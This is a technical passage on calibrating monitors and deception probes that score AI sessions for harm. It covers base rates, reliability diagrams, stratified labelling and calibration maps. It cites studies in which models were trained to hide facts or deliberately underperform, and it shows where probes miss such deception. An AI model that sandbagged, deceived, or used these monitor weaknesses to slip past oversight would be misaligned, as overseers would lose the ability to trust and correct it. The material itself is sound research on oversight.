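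Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should have been the score that 1% of responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and took the value that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on one test set, made up of role-playing scenarios, from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher, which implies that the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

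The next table applies Bayes' rule to both ends of the original range and to the corrected figure, with an FPR of 1% throughout.

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Precision at 95% detection | Precision at 99% detection | Precision at 73.2% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 50% | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.98% | 0.73% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095% | 0.0099% | 0.0073% |

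The chance that an alarm is real depends far more on the base rate than on the drop from 96% to 73.2%. If one response in a hundred is deceptive, about half of the alarms are real, which would be good enough for many kinds of audit. If one in a million is deceptive, there are roughly 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Nobody knows which row describes the models now in use, and the base rate probably varies with the model and the task.

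The table also assumes that the two error rates hold in deployment, but either could change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the FPR on everyday requests that had nothing to do with deception. The probe's scores were much lower on these requests than on honest answers in the deception tests, and they suggested that it may partly detect text about deception. Its FPR could therefore be well above 1% on a service where people discuss fraud or write crime fiction.

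The detection rate may not carry over either. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a fact or a habit, such as deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions, and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they were aware of it. They trained a new probe of the same design for each model. The probes' median balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 when models were prompted to lie. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the TPR is four percentage points above the FPR. In most such cases an alarm would hardly change the odds of deception.

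Bayes' rule also requires the detection rate and the false positive rate (FPR) to use the same alarm unit. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive trajectories, which are complete runs of an agent, at an FPR of 2%, and only 18.9% at an FPR of 1%. The detection rate counts trajectories, but the FPR is the share of neutral turns flagged. If benign trajectories have 20 turns, the FPR per trajectory could be up to 20 times the FPR per turn, so the precision of an alarm is uncertain by up to the same factor.

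### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

Operators rarely know the base rate. They can estimate it by labelling a random sample of sessions, but in the running example a sample of 10,000 would contain one harmful session on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Stratified labelling, which samples high-scoring sessions more heavily, makes better use of the labels. Two other methods estimate the base rate from the scores of unlabelled traffic, since more harmful sessions should produce more high scores.

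The simpler method starts from the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, q. Harmful and benign sessions both contribute to it:

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so π = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

The operator measures the TPR and FPR on labelled data and q on live traffic. This method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the TPR and FPR differ. Lipton and colleagues call the general version, for any number of classes, black-box shift estimation. They prove that the estimate approaches the true rate as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, and that the possible error is larger for classifiers that separate the classes poorly.

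Saerens and colleagues use an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts by guessing that the base rate is the same as in training. It corrects each session's probability for the current guess, then averages the corrected probabilities over all the unlabelled sessions to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. With balanced training data, the first pass in the running example would lower the guess from 50% to 3.4%. This method uses the whole range of scores, but it needs the probe's probabilities to be reasonably well calibrated for the training mix.

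Both methods can give inaccurate estimates even when the event is fairly common. In an artificial test, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on balanced classes, then used it to estimate the share of a class that made up 10% of the new data. EM gave 14.7% on average, and the method based on error rates gave 18.1%.

An error of that size would make the estimate useless when one session in 10,000 is harmful. In the running example, the monitor flags 1.0094% of sessions, and harmful sessions account for less than 0.01 percentage points of that. If the operator thinks the FPR is 1.00% but it is really 1.02%, the estimated base rate is three times the true rate. If the FPR is really 0.98%, the estimate is negative. Labelling a million benign sessions would still leave a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points in the FPR, which is as large as the base rate itself. The daily number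 of false alarms also varies by about 100 by chance. Averaging over several months would reduce that variation but not the error in the FPR.

EM can estimate the base rate better if the operator knows the exact shape of both score distributions. Above a score of 4.5, the running example has about 31 harmful sessions a day and only three or four benign ones, so the highest scores give a good estimate of the base rate. But a real operator has to learn the distribution of the highest benign scores from labelled data, which contains very few of them. If 300 benign sessions a day came from people testing their own company's defences and scored just like harmful ones, EM would estimate about 400 harmful sessions a day instead of 100. The simpler method has the same weakness when used with a stricter threshold, which removes most of the false alarms but requires an accurate FPR for the rarest benign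 scores.

### Reporting a range of base rates

An operator who can't pin down the base rate should report probabilities for several plausible ones. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, make a related proposal for systems that detect faked video and voice calls, which is to report precision together with the deployment base rate it assumes. For three scores in the running example, the probability of harm would be:

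| Score | 1 in 100,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A session that scores 6 is almost certainly harmful in every column, and one that scores 2.33 is almost certainly benign, so the base rate hardly matters for either decision. For a session that scores 4, the right action may well depend on the base rate, and a single figure of 23% would hide that the probability ranges from 3% to 75%. If the operator would send the session to a reviewer at both 3% and 75%, there is little point in spending more on labels to narrow the range.

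Products and groups of users with different base rates need separate probabilities. Suppose that 90 of the 100 harmful sessions come from a tool for security professionals with 100,000 sessions a day, and the other ten from a general chat product with 900,000. If the scores within each class are distributed the same way in both products, a session that scores 4 has a 73% chance of being harmful in the security tool and a 3% chance in the chat product. The overall figure of 23% is correct on average but wrong for both products. The security tool would probably need its own FPR as well, because legitimate security work often resembles an attack.

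## Checking calibration with reliability diagrams when harm is rare

After the base-rate correction, the operator still needs to check the predicted probabilities against labelled sessions that were not used to train the probe or set its probabilities. The usual tool is a reliability diagram, which plots observed harm frequency against predicted probability. When one session in ten thousand is harmful, a standard diagram shows almost nothing about calibration, and the usual summary numbers can make a badly calibrated monitor look good.

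### Drawing and reading the diagram

The operator sorts the labelled sessions into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin becomes one point, with its mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of its sessions that were harmful on the vertical axis. If the monitor is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Each point should have a confidence interval, and a histogram below the plot should show how many sessions each bin holds.

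Suppose 40 sessions have predictions between 0.6 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.65, and 18 of them are harmful. The point goes at (0.65, 0.45), with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.60. The interval excludes 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the bin held only ten sessions, five of them harmful, the interval would run from 0.24 to 0.76, and the operator could learn very little from the point.

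The choice of bins can change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Their alternative determines the bins from the data. It assumes that harm never becomes less frequent as the predicted probability rises, and merges neighbouring predictions until the observed frequencies fit that assumption. They also describe two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows how far a perfectly calibrated monitor's curve could deviate from it by chance. A confidence band lies around the monitor's actual curve and shows where the true frequencies probably are. Both assume that the cases are independent, so they will be too narrow if many sessions come from the same few users.

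Three common faults have recognisable shapes. The next table gives the observed frequency of harm at three predictions.

| Fault | Predicted 0.1 | Predicted 0.5 | Predicted 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence: logits twice too large | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Underconfidence: logits half the right size | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Constant offset: odds of harm ten times too high | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

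An overconfident monitor gives a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident monitor gives a steeper curve. An offset puts the whole curve on one side of the diagonal, as happens when a probe trained on balanced classes is used on traffic in which harm is rarer. If both axes show logits instead of probabilities, all three curves become straight lines. The slope then measures over- or underconfidence, and a line parallel to the diagonal means a constant offset.

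Safety classifiers that read text are often overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found overconfidence in six of nine models. A probe's overconfidence can depend on how it pools tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast would be correct. Attention probes were persistently overconfident, while probes that pooled tokens by their covariance ranked forecasts equally well and were far better calibrated.

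### ECE, Brier score and log loss

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If n_k of the n sessions fall in bin k, then

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |observed frequency in bin k − mean prediction in bin k|.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the name "estimated calibration error" because the number comes from a finite sample. It also defines the maximum calibration error as the largest gap in any bin.

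The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Let p be the prediction for a session, and let y be 1 if the session is harmful and 0 if it is benign. Then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

log loss = average of −y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p).

Log loss is the cross-entropy that researchers minimise when they train a probe. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so a monitor gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the true probability. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and it is infinite if the monitor gives a harmful session zero probability of harm.

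The Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a monitor that always outputs the base rate. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated predictions score than that monitor. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the predictions lowers their score. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate all three by rescoring the same cases with recalibrated predictions. The same split works for log loss.

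Here are the values for four monitors in the running example, assuming unlimited labels:

| Monitor | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with correct probabilities | 0 | 0.000061 | 0.00031 |
| Always outputs 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000100 | 0.00102 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000100 | infinite |
| Same probe, no base-rate correction | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.060 |

The monitor that always outputs the base rate has a perfect ECE but is useless, and its Brier score consists entirely of the uncertainty term. The correct probe has the same uncertainty term, but its discrimination term subtracts 0.000039, which lowers its Brier score by 39%.

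The last row is more worrying because its ECE of 0.034 looks good, yet the monitor overstates the odds of harm ten-thousandfold and predicts about 34,000 harmful sessions a day instead of 100. ECE measures absolute gaps, and when almost every true probability is close to zero, a small absolute gap can be a very large relative error. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure based on statistical tests, whose scale does not depend on how rare the event is. A simpler check is to compare the sum of the predicted probabilities with the estimated number of harmful sessions, which would reveal this monitor's error.

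### Why a binned ECE can be too low or too high

Errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a bin holds 100 sessions predicted at 0.45, of which 55 are harmful, and 100 predicted at 0.55, of which 45 are harmful. The mean prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction is wrong by 0.1. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning never overstates the true calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. For a recalibrated classifier on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

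Sampling noise has the opposite effect. If a monitor correctly gives ten sessions a probability of 0.1, the observed frequency matches the prediction only when exactly one of them is harmful. The expected squared gap is 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009, although the true gap is zero. With B bins and n labels, the bias in the squared calibration error is roughly proportional to B/n. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology, which subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin:

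squared calibration error = Σ (n_k/n) × [(p_k − y_k)² − y_k(1 − y_k)/(n_k − 1)],

where p_k is the monitor's output in bin k and y_k the observed frequency. They prove that the number of labels needed then grows with the square root of B instead of with B. The result applies to monitors that output a limited set of probabilities. For a monitor with continuous outputs, the correction removes the noise but can't recover errors that cancelled within a bin. It also does little for a bin in which the operator found no harmful sessions, because the estimated noise there is zero.

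Kumar and colleagues use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases, because sparsely filled bins give noisy estimates. In the running example, neither equal-width nor equal-mass bins work. Ten equal-width bins put all but about 147 of the day's million sessions in the lowest bin. With ten equal-mass bins, the top bin holds 100,000 sessions and nearly all the harm. Predictions in that bin range from 0.0006% to almost 100% and average 0.1%, so it can't show whether about 90% of the sessions given a 90% probability of harm are actually harmful.

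Better bins won't help if the sample has too few high-probability sessions to fill them. Only about 47 sessions in the million should get a probability above one half. A random sample of 10,000 labelled sessions would contain, on average, 0.5 of these and one harmful session in total. Collecting 100 sessions from the upper half of the scale would take about two million labels. Adding known attacks to the sample would fill the upper bins, but the diagram would then describe a mix of sessions that doesn't match the service's real traffic.

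### Labelling by score band

The monitor has already scored every session, so the operator can use the scores to decide which sessions to label. The operator divides the traffic into score bands, labels a larger share of sessions in the higher bands, and weights each labelled session by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the operator labels half the sessions in a band, each labelled session counts as two.

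The next table shows an invented audit of one day in the running example. The monitor's probabilities are correct, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Score band | Sessions | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Mean prediction | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 977,154 | 2,000 | 489 | 0 | 0.0002% | 0% (0–0.19%) |
| 2 to 3 | 21,412 | 2,000 | 10.7 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.05% (0.01–0.28%) |
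| 3 to 4 | 1,352 | 676 | 2 | 17 | 2.5% | 2.5% (1.6–4.0%) |
| 4 to 5 | 66 | 66 | 1 | 34 | 52% | 52% (40–63%) |
| Above 5 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 98% | 100% (81–100%) |

With 4,758 labels, fewer than half as many as in the random sample, the operator finds 68 harmful sessions instead of one. The frequency within a band needs no weights, because every session in the band had the same chance of selection. Measures that combine bands, including the base rate, ECE and Brier score, must be weighted. Weighting the harmful sessions gives an estimate of 10.7 + 34 + 34 + 16, or about 95 a day, close to the true 100.

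On ordinary axes, the three lowest bands would all sit in the bottom-left corner, within 3% of the origin. All five bands are easy to tell apart on logit axes, where their predictions are at about −13, −7.4, −3.7, 0.1 and 4. Frequencies of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite logits, so for bands with those frequencies the operator can draw the finite end of the interval with an arrow pointing outwards.

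These bands are still wide. Predictions in the band from 3 to 4 range from 0.5% to 23%, so overestimates and underestimates within it could cancel out. Narrower bands would need labels from several days. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), on evaluating classifiers for very rare classes, used 256 bands. It set their edges with a standard survey-sampling rule that adds up the square roots of the counts along the scale and divides the total into equal steps. This gives sparse regions more bands than equal-mass bins would.

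### What a lightly sampled band can hide

The audit tests the high probabilities fairly well but provides little evidence about harm that the probe misses. Finding no harm in 2,000 sessions from the lowest band is consistent with a frequency of up to 0.19%, or almost 1,900 harmful sessions a day that the probe scores as safe. Confirming the predicted frequency of 0.0002% directly would require labeling more than a million sessions.

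Suppose one of the 2,000 sessions is harmful. It has a weight of 489, so the estimated number of harmful sessions jumps from 95 to about 583. If the monitor's predictions were correct, this would happen in only about one audit in 215. It could be bad luck, but a wrong label or a kind of attack that the probe misses is more likely. The operator shouldn't discard the case just because it is an outlier, since the estimate is unbiased only if rare cases like this one keep their full weight.

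Wrong labels are a serious possibility, because the judge in the earlier example, which labels 0.1% of benign sessions harmful, would produce about two false positives in the lowest band. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when estimating the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. When an estimate changes enough to trigger an alert, the team relabels the same sample and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to specialists before accepting the change as real. A monitoring team could do the same, then label more of the low band and report the estimate with and without the surprising case.

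*Agile Modeling* (2023), a system for building image classifiers quickly, sampled its evaluation images by score band and left the results unweighted. The paper notes that weighting would remove the sampling bias but give the largest band an extremely large weight. Unweighted results may be good enough for comparing two classifiers on the same sample, but they can't be used to estimate a base rate or a deployment ECE, because the audit's mix of sessions differs from the mix in deployment.

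Sampling high-scoring items too heavily can also widen the confidence interval. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that every item can be selected. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

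*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines sampling by score with bands. The resulting estimate of a classifier's error rate is unbiased as long as every case that might be an error has some chance of selection. In one test with 100 labels, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. In another, sampling by score without bands did better, so adding bands isn't always worth the extra complexity.

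Once an operator has measured the frequency of harm in each score band, they can also estimate how common harm is in unlabelled traffic. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) multiplies each band's frequency by the share of views in that band and adds up the results. Across several large experiments, these estimates closely matched those from reference labels. The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of harm in the new traffic as in the labelled traffic.

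### Two published calibration checks

McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their three best probe designs on six datasets. Most of the curves lie above the diagonal, which means the probes underestimated how often GPT-4o had labelled a conversation high-stakes. Calibration was worst on two datasets, probably for different reasons. The medical dialogue test set has only 86 cases, so each bin holds very few. The mental health test set has 540, but the probes ranked its cases poorly, which suggests they hadn't learned what high stakes look like there. Most of the language-model monitors in the comparison were poorly calibrated too.

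In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say that underestimation needn't matter for filtering but would need correcting before the scores are used for decisions that affect users. They also report that human annotators agreed with the GPT-4o labels 86.7% of the time, and with each other 77.6% of the time. The gap between the probes and the labels therefore partly reflects how GPT-4o applied a vague concept.

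The test sets contained equal numbers of high- and low-stakes cases, with ambiguous ones removed, so the probe might err in the opposite direction in deployment. Suppose 73% of the test cases with a score of 0.5 are high-stakes, which makes the score too low on that test set. If only 5% of conversations on a real service were high-stakes, the correct probability at the same score would be about 12%, and 0.5 would be much too high.

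The second check comes from *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that inspects an AI agent's plan, rather than activations, before the agent runs any tools. One component is a logistic regression on nine features of the plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to the raw scores, lowered the regression's ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and its Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041.

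Those figures come from 128 test plans in 15 bins of equal width, an average of fewer than nine plans per bin. Hossain and colleagues therefore treat the diagram as a qualitative check and rely on ECE and the Brier score instead, but a 15-bin ECE has just as little data per bin. On 128 plans, an ECE of 0.013 means that the predictions and labels differ by a total of 1.7 plans across all the bins. If perfectly calibrated predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, noise alone would give an ECE of around 0.1. A value as low as 0.013 is plausible only if most predictions are close to 0 or 1, which would leave few plans for checking calibration in the middle of the scale.

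Harm isn't rare in this test either, since 103 of the 128 plans are unsafe. A monitor that always output 0.80 would have had an ECE of about 0.005, lower than the calibrated score's. The published results are also inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.70, the calibrated score caught only 38% of the unsafe plans, so the other 64 must have scored below 0.70. Those plans alone would give a Brier score of at least 0.045, above the reported 0.041. The training, validation and test sets add up to 491 cases, although the benchmark has 428, so some cases may appear in more than one set. The calibration step may well have helped, but these numbers are weak evidence that a NEXUS score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of harm.

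### Calibration within subgroups

A diagram can look perfect overall while the monitor is wrong for everyone in it. Suppose 1,000 sessions receive a probability of 0.2, half of them in English and half in other languages:

| Group | Sessions | Harmful | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Other languages | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The overall point lies on the diagonal, but the monitor estimates twice the actual risk for English sessions and understates it by a third for the others. If the operator interrupts every session to which the monitor assigns a probability of at least 0.2, nine in ten of the interrupted English sessions at this score will be benign, compared with seven in ten of the others.

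*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures this kind of error as the difference between two groups' observed frequencies at the same score. The difference can be positive at some scores and negative at others. A monitor might overstate the risk for English sessions at low scores and understate it at high ones, so the average difference over all scores could be close to zero. The operator should therefore draw a separate curve for each group.

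Grouping loss is the variation in true probability among cases with the same score. In the table, the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. Their variance is 0.01, so knowing the language would improve the Brier score at this prediction by 0.01. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that binning inflates estimates of grouping loss, because cases in one bin have different scores and so would differ in risk even without hidden groups. Binning also distorts comparisons between groups. If one group's sessions cluster near the top of a wide bin, they will be harmful more often than the other group's, even if the monitor is calibrated for both. Comparing each group's observed frequency of harm with its own mean prediction avoids most of this error.

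Product, language, type of task and session length are obvious ways to group sessions for these checks. One audit can cover all of them if the operator records each session's groups and weight. Rare harm limits how finely the audit can be divided. The band from 4 to 5 has 66 sessions, so ten languages would average fewer than seven each, and the operator would have to combine several weeks of data. Checking 20 groups in five bands also means 100 comparisons, of which about five would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance even if the monitor were perfectly calibrated. An operator who finds a surprising gap in one group should confirm it on new labels before giving that group its own calibration map.

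## Fitting the map from scores to probabilities

A calibration map is a function that turns a probe's score into a probability. The operator fits it on labelled sessions and then applies it to every new score. The labelled sessions must be separate from those used to train the probe. Otherwise, the map would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1, according to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. If the share of harmful sessions differs between the calibration set and live traffic, the operator also has to correct for the base rate.

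### Platt scaling

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score:

logit = a·s + b, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·s + b))).

The operator has only two numbers to fit, the slope a and the offset b. This form is exactly right when the benign and harmful scores are both normally distributed with the same variance. Call the two means μ₀ and μ₁ and the shared variance v. The densities are the same constant times e^(−(s − μ₀)²/2v) and e^(−(s − μ₁)²/2v), so the logarithm of their ratio is

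ln(f₁/f₀) = [(s − μ₀)² − (s − μ₁)²]/(2v) = (μ₁ − μ₀)/v × (s − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2).

The s² terms cancel because the variances are equal, so the log-odds are linear in s. In the running example, μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 4 and v = 1, which gives log-odds of 4s − 8 for balanced classes. Subtracting 9.21 for the base rate in deployment gives 4s − 17.21. The probability of harm therefore reaches 50% at a score of 2 on a balanced test set and at 4.30 on live traffic.

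*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) points out that the scores don't have to be normal, as long as the log of the density ratio is linear in the score. Normal scores with unequal variances break this condition. If the benign scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the balanced log-odds would be −0.28s² + 4s − 7.6. This curve flattens as scores rise, so a line that fits the middle scores would overstate the risk at high scores.

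To fit a and b, the operator minimises cross-entropy on the calibration set. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) proves that this problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The paper also shows that Platt's published code could fail when probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because the computer rounded 1 − p to zero and then took its logarithm. Lin, Lin and Weng's version avoids this by rearranging the formula so that 1 − p never appears. A monitor should likewise store logits and convert them to probabilities only for display.

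Platt also replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets, (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and benign cases. With 100 of each, the targets are 0.990 and 0.0098. They keep the slope finite when the probe separates the two classes perfectly, but they can badly distort the probabilities when harm is rare. Even if 100 harmful and 100 benign scores followed the bell curves of the running example exactly, the soft targets would lower the fitted slope from 4 to about 2.5. After the base-rate correction, a session that scores 4.30 would get a probability of 3% instead of 50%. An operator who needs accurate probabilities for high scores should fit the map with both soft and plain labels. A large gap between the two maps means the calibration set is too small.

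### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the probe's logit by a single number T:

p = σ(s/T).

In temperature scaling, a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The method is Platt scaling with the offset fixed at zero, so a score of 0 always gives 50%. In the running example, half of all benign sessions score above 0, and temperature scaling would give each of them a probability of harm above 50%.

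Shen (2026) proves a general version of this limit in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. If a model always states a confidence above 50% but gets fewer than half its answers right, no temperature can bring its ECE below the gap between 50% and its accuracy. Shen asked eleven small models to state their confidence in their answers to two sets of questions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the ECE ended up within about one percentage point of the predicted minimum. Adding an offset, as Platt scaling does, removes this limit.

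Temperature scaling suits a probe that is overconfident but has the right offset for its training mix. Overfitting had doubled the logits of the probe in the section on base rates, so that probe needs T = 2. The operator has to apply the temperature before the base-rate correction. An output of 99% then becomes 91% after scaling and 0.1% after the correction, which is the correct probability. In the opposite order, the temperature would also halve the base-rate correction, and the result would be 9%.

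### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. Among the maps that meet this condition, it finds the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between labels and probabilities. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the cases by score and starts with each label as its own block. It then merges neighboring blocks whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher average, and stops when no such pair is left.

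Suppose nine cases, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first 1 is followed by two 0s, so these three cases merge into a block with an average of 1/3. The next 1 and 0 merge into a block with an average of 1/2. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1. This method can fit any rising shape, but here it assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and exactly 1, which nine cases are too few to justify.

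Histogram binning is a simpler method in which the operator divides the range of scores into bins and uses the share of harmful cases in each bin as the probability for new sessions that fall in it. The probabilities don't have to rise from one bin to the next, so with few cases a higher score can get a lower probability. In the audit from the previous section, every session in the band from 4 to 5 would get 52%, although the true probability rises from 23% to 94% across the band.

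In scaling-binning, a method from Kumar and colleagues, the operator first fits a parametric map such as Platt's, then groups its outputs into bins and replaces each output with its bin's average. The fitted map reduces noise, and binning leaves few distinct outputs, so the operator can measure calibration error reliably. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses the method as a baseline.

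### Beta calibration

Beta calibration adds a third parameter to Platt scaling. It starts from the sigmoid's output q = σ(s) and sets

logit = a·ln q − b·ln(1 − q) + c.

Kull and colleagues derived this map by assuming that, within each class, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. The operator can fit it with ordinary logistic regression on two inputs, ln q and −ln(1 − q). If a or b is negative, the map could fall as the score rises, so the operator should set that parameter to zero and refit.

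When a = b, the formula reduces to a·s + c, which is Platt scaling on the raw score. When they differ, the logit has slope a at very low scores and slope b at very high scores. A probe whose harmful scores are more spread out than its benign ones might need two different slopes. At high scores, q can round to exactly 1, so it is safer to calculate −ln(1 − q) as ln(1 + e^s).

Kull and colleagues compared the maps on 41 datasets with seven kinds of classifier. Beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling for four of the seven and never significantly worse. However, they applied Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits, so it couldn't leave a well-calibrated classifier unchanged and might make it worse. Applying Platt scaling to a probe's raw score avoids this problem, so beta calibration would probably have a smaller advantage for probes.

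### The upper tail

Monitors act on the highest scores, where labelled sessions are scarcest, so an average measure of calibration error isn't enough. In the 2025 comparison *Calibration Meets Reality*, Platt scaling and isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.157 to 0.039 and 0.032 respectively, but the largest error in any one bin rose from 0.36 to 0.46 and 0.48.

Platt scaling extends its fitted line to scores higher than any in the calibration set, whether or not the line still holds there. Suppose again that 300 benign sessions a day come from people testing their own company's defences and score just like harmful ones. At high scores there are three benign sessions for every harmful one, so the true probability levels off at 25%. A calibration set with 2,000 random benign sessions would have a 55% chance of containing none of the testers' sessions. If it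 contained none, Platt scaling would give a session that scores 6 a probability of 99.9%. Labelling all the sessions that score above 5 on a single day would reveal the error, since only about 16 of the 64 would be harmful.

Isotonic regression assigns 100% to every score above the highest benign case in the calibration set. In the running example, the highest score among 1,000 benign sessions would average about 3.24. On live traffic, about 676 sessions a day score above that, and only 78 of them are harmful. The base-rate correction can't fix this, because a probability of 100% has infinite log-odds. Capping the map at 99% before the correction makes the highest probabilities too low, because the correction turns 99% into 1% and no session can get more than that. It is better to weight each calibration case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that isotonic regression is fitted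 to the deployment mix.

The flat steps also create ties. The monitor can't rank sessions on the same step, and a threshold has to include all of them or none. In Shen's study, isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, and sometimes into one, while Platt scaling kept them all. The operator can avoid the ties by ranking sessions by their raw scores and using the isotonic map only to report probabilities.

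| Map | What happens at the highest scores | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | The line continues toward 100% | Plot observed frequencies on logit axes and look for a bend |
| Temperature scaling | The line continues, with no offset to adjust | Compare total predicted harm with total observed harm |
| Isotonic regression | The probability stays at the level of the last step | Count the harmful and benign cases on that step |
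| Histogram binning | All scores in the top bin get one probability | Move the bin edges and see how much the probability changes |
| Beta calibration | The line continues with slope b | Refit without the ten highest cases and compare b |

Even if the log-odds are linear in the score, a small calibration set leaves the slope uncertain. The next table shows the effect on a session in the running example that scores 4.30 and has a true probability of 50% in deployment. The ranges are large-sample approximations that assume Platt scaling with plain labels and a known base rate.

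| Harmful cases | Benign cases | 95% range for the fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% to 80% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 34% to 66% |

With 100 cases of each kind, the map gives almost no information about this session. Adding benign cases helps more than collecting ten times as many of both kinds, because only a large benign sample contains sessions with scores near 4. The operator can build such a sample by drawing 100,000 random sessions, labeling only the 140 or so that score above 3, and treating the rest as benign. Only one or two of the unlabeled sessions would be harmful.

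### Sparse-autoencoder features

A feature from a sparse autoencoder needs a different kind of map because its value is usually exactly zero. Tillman and Mossing set values below a shared cutoff to zero and left the rest unchanged. The average feature in their dictionary is active on only one token in 8,000. A single Platt curve would have to fit both the many zeros and the few positive values, and might fit neither.

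The operator can estimate the probability of harm separately for sessions where the feature's value is zero, then fit a map to the positive values alone. Suppose a feature is active in 60 of the running example's 100 harmful sessions and in 2,000 of the benign ones. When it is active, the probability of harm averages 2.9%, and a Platt curve can show how that probability changes with the feature's value. When it is zero, the probability is 0.004%, compared with a base rate of 0.01%. The operator can calculate the 0.004% using Bayes' rule, from the base rate and the share of each class with a value of zero (40% of harmful sessions and 99.8% of benign ones), because measuring it directly would require labelling a vast number of sessions.

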